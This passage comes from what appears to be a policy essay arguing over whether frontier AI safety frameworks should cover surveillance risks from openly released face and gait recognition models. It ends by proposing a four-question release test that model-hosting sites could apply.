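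This kind of resilience can also decline because of the release. Tse and colleagues judge it at the time of release and consider the threshold crossed when the other three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. They give no formula, but a simple example shows what a single judgement would miss. Suppose the gait encoder initially creates 40 units of risk in a society that can absorb 100. Growing galleries then raise the risk by 20% a year, while the capacity to absorb it falls by 5% a year as agencies come to rely on the system:

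risk after four years = 40 × 1.2⁴ ≈ 83

capacity after four years = 100 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 81

The release looks safe by a wide margin on the first day but crosses the threshold in the fourth year. The numbers are invented, but any model whose risk grows faster than society's ability to cope will follow the same course. Tse and colleagues allow a developer to move a released model into the red zone later, but acknowledge that only measures taken by others can then reduce the harm.

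With these changes, the gait encoder belongs in the yellow zone, where developers use staged release, hosted access or access for vetted researchers. The original rules would have let the laboratory post the weights with no restrictions.

### Why usage policies do not fill the gap

Companies put their rules about surveillance in their usage policies, which tell customers what they may do with a product. OpenAI's policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement and face recognition databases made without people's consent. Anthropic's policy has barred customers from tracking people without their consent, including by face recognition.

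The companies intend their frameworks to leave less severe harms to other safeguards. OpenAI notes that its other safety measures deal with many harms below its framework's threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise leaves risks that are not severe to Google's wider responsibility practices. This is reasonable for a hosted model, since the company can enforce its policy.

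The safety framework applies before release, when a company can still decide to withhold the weights, but it omits surveillance. The usage policy covers surveillance, but the company cannot enforce it on people who run downloaded weights. A developer of open models would therefore need a rule about surveillance in its release process as well as in its terms of use.

### The case for leaving it out

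Companies that add every serious harm to their frameworks may weaken their response to the worst ones. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Halting development makes sense for a model that could help cause a pandemic but is excessive for one that makes stalking easier. Free face encoders already exist, so a low threshold for identifying people would also catch many image models that add almost no danger. Staff would then learn to treat crossed thresholds as routine.

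Other laws also apply, including privacy law and the EU's AI Act, but they mostly bind operators and do little to help a developer decide whether to give unknown operators a new capability.

The most practical objection to applying frontier safety frameworks to recognition models is that many of their developers lack the resources to follow them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that governing frontier AI is feasible partly because only a few firms build the most capable systems, so governments can monitor them without much new staff. Narrow recognition models, however, come from universities, small companies and individuals. Three people wrote the OpenFace paper, and they could not have run the committees, audits and repeated tests that a company with thousands of employees can manage.

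Adding surveillance to the frameworks may also achieve little, because their existing commitments are often vague. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and many commitments used phrases such as "may consider" that leave the company free to do as it likes. The scores measure only written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

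### The case for including it

The main reasons for frontier safety frameworks to cover surveillance are that nobody can undo an open release and that small increases in risk add up. Bengio and colleagues make both points about general-purpose models, and both apply equally to a face encoder.

Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified, according to Stelling and colleagues. A company that tests only for a fixed list of dangers will not discover that a new image model can recognise strangers until someone outside the company does. Harms that build up slowly are especially easy to miss, because no single incident forces the company to reconsider.

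Frameworks could cover surveillance without treating it as severely as biological weapons. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, a set of thresholds for significant risks that fall short of its critical levels. It uses them for CBRN weapons and for automated AI research and misalignment, and says it may add others. It could add a threshold for identifying strangers, with proportionate measures such as a hosted release. This would address much of the worry that including surveillance would dilute the severe category.

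*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a recent international report, also supports a broader approach. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) count models at the frontier of a specialised field as frontier AI, with no minimum size, and count the infringement of people's rights as an AI incident. A leading gait encoder could meet the first part of their definition, although they expect such systems will typically be built on a large foundation model.

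Qiao and colleagues advise sustained monitoring and early adjustment for harms that accumulate slowly. If a harm would be widespread and hard to reverse, they also recommend testing before release and setting thresholds in advance. Surveillance with open models fits both descriptions. Monitoring alone would not be enough, because the developer cannot adjust copies that people have already downloaded.

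NTIA was more permissive about large open models in 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and advised the US government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. It also recognised that evidence of a danger might appear only after developers had released the models that pose it. That delay is longer for entrenching harms, since years can pass before anyone outside an agency learns how the agency uses a tool.

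The objections are strongest for narrow models and weakest for the large companies' own vision-language models. Those companies already have frameworks, testing staff and products that can match faces to names, so they could add a lower threshold for surveillance with little extra work. A university laboratory with a gait encoder needs a much shorter document.

### Four questions for an entrenching harm

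A workable test for recognition models would have four questions, the first three about the model and the fourth about the series of releases it belongs to.

| Question | Evidence to collect | Result that counts against open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Could anyone undo the harm after a few years of use? | Who would hold the galleries, and whether a court or regulator could reach them | Many unknown holders, or holders abroad who can ignore an order |
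| How many people could users search for, and how fast would that number grow? | Existing photographs, recordings and footage, and how long operators keep them | Large archives that become searchable as soon as the weights are public |
| Is this the first free model with the capability? | Tests against the best free model, including after training on local data | The free model mostly fails and the new one mostly succeeds |
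| How far have recent releases moved the technology? | Error rates compared with a fixed earlier date | Errors have halved since that date |

Harms that look alike at first can differ in whether they can be undone. Facebook could delete its face templates, but nobody could order the deletion of thousands of private galleries whose owners are unknown. A developer should therefore ask what would remain if everyone agreed in five years that the release had been a mistake. A photo album program would leave little harm, but a gait encoder used across city camera networks would leave behind galleries, contracts and staff habits.

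For the second question, a developer can estimate how many people a new model exposes:

people newly findable = people in the archive × (new success rate − old success rate)

Suppose a transport authority has footage of two million regular passengers. If the best free gait encoder finds 30% of them and the new one finds 80%, the release lets the authority find another million people without adding cameras. If the authority films 200,000 new people each year, the difference grows by 100,000 a year. The developer should measure both rates in a gallery of realistic size, because small benchmarks would exaggerate them.

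For the third and fourth questions, which compare a model with existing tools, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks use different baselines. OpenAI asks whether a danger was already possible with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind considers the current capabilities and safeguards of other public models, and treats the added risk of its own release as low if similar models are available with few safeguards.

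Comparing a new model with today's models suits the third question, and comparing it with models from a fixed earlier date suits the fourth. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk against their competitors could weaken their standards together. Using a fixed date prevents this. Under that rule, a series of encoders that each removed a tenth of the remaining errors would trigger a review at the seventh release.

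A threshold other than halving might suit voice or gait better. The rule also needs someone other than the developers to keep the record, because the developer of the seventh encoder has little reason to take responsibility for the first six. Conferences and model-hosting sites are better placed to do this. Tse and colleagues regard hosting sites as the natural place for access controls once developers have given up their own.

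A hosting site could ask the four questions on its upload form for any model that recognises people, and require approval for downloads when the answers are poor. Three researchers could answer them in a few days, using tests they would run for a paper anyway. A developer who disliked the result could still post the weights elsewhere. But removal from the main sites is a significant barrier to casual misusers, according to Bengio and colleagues, and a free face encoder helps these people most.
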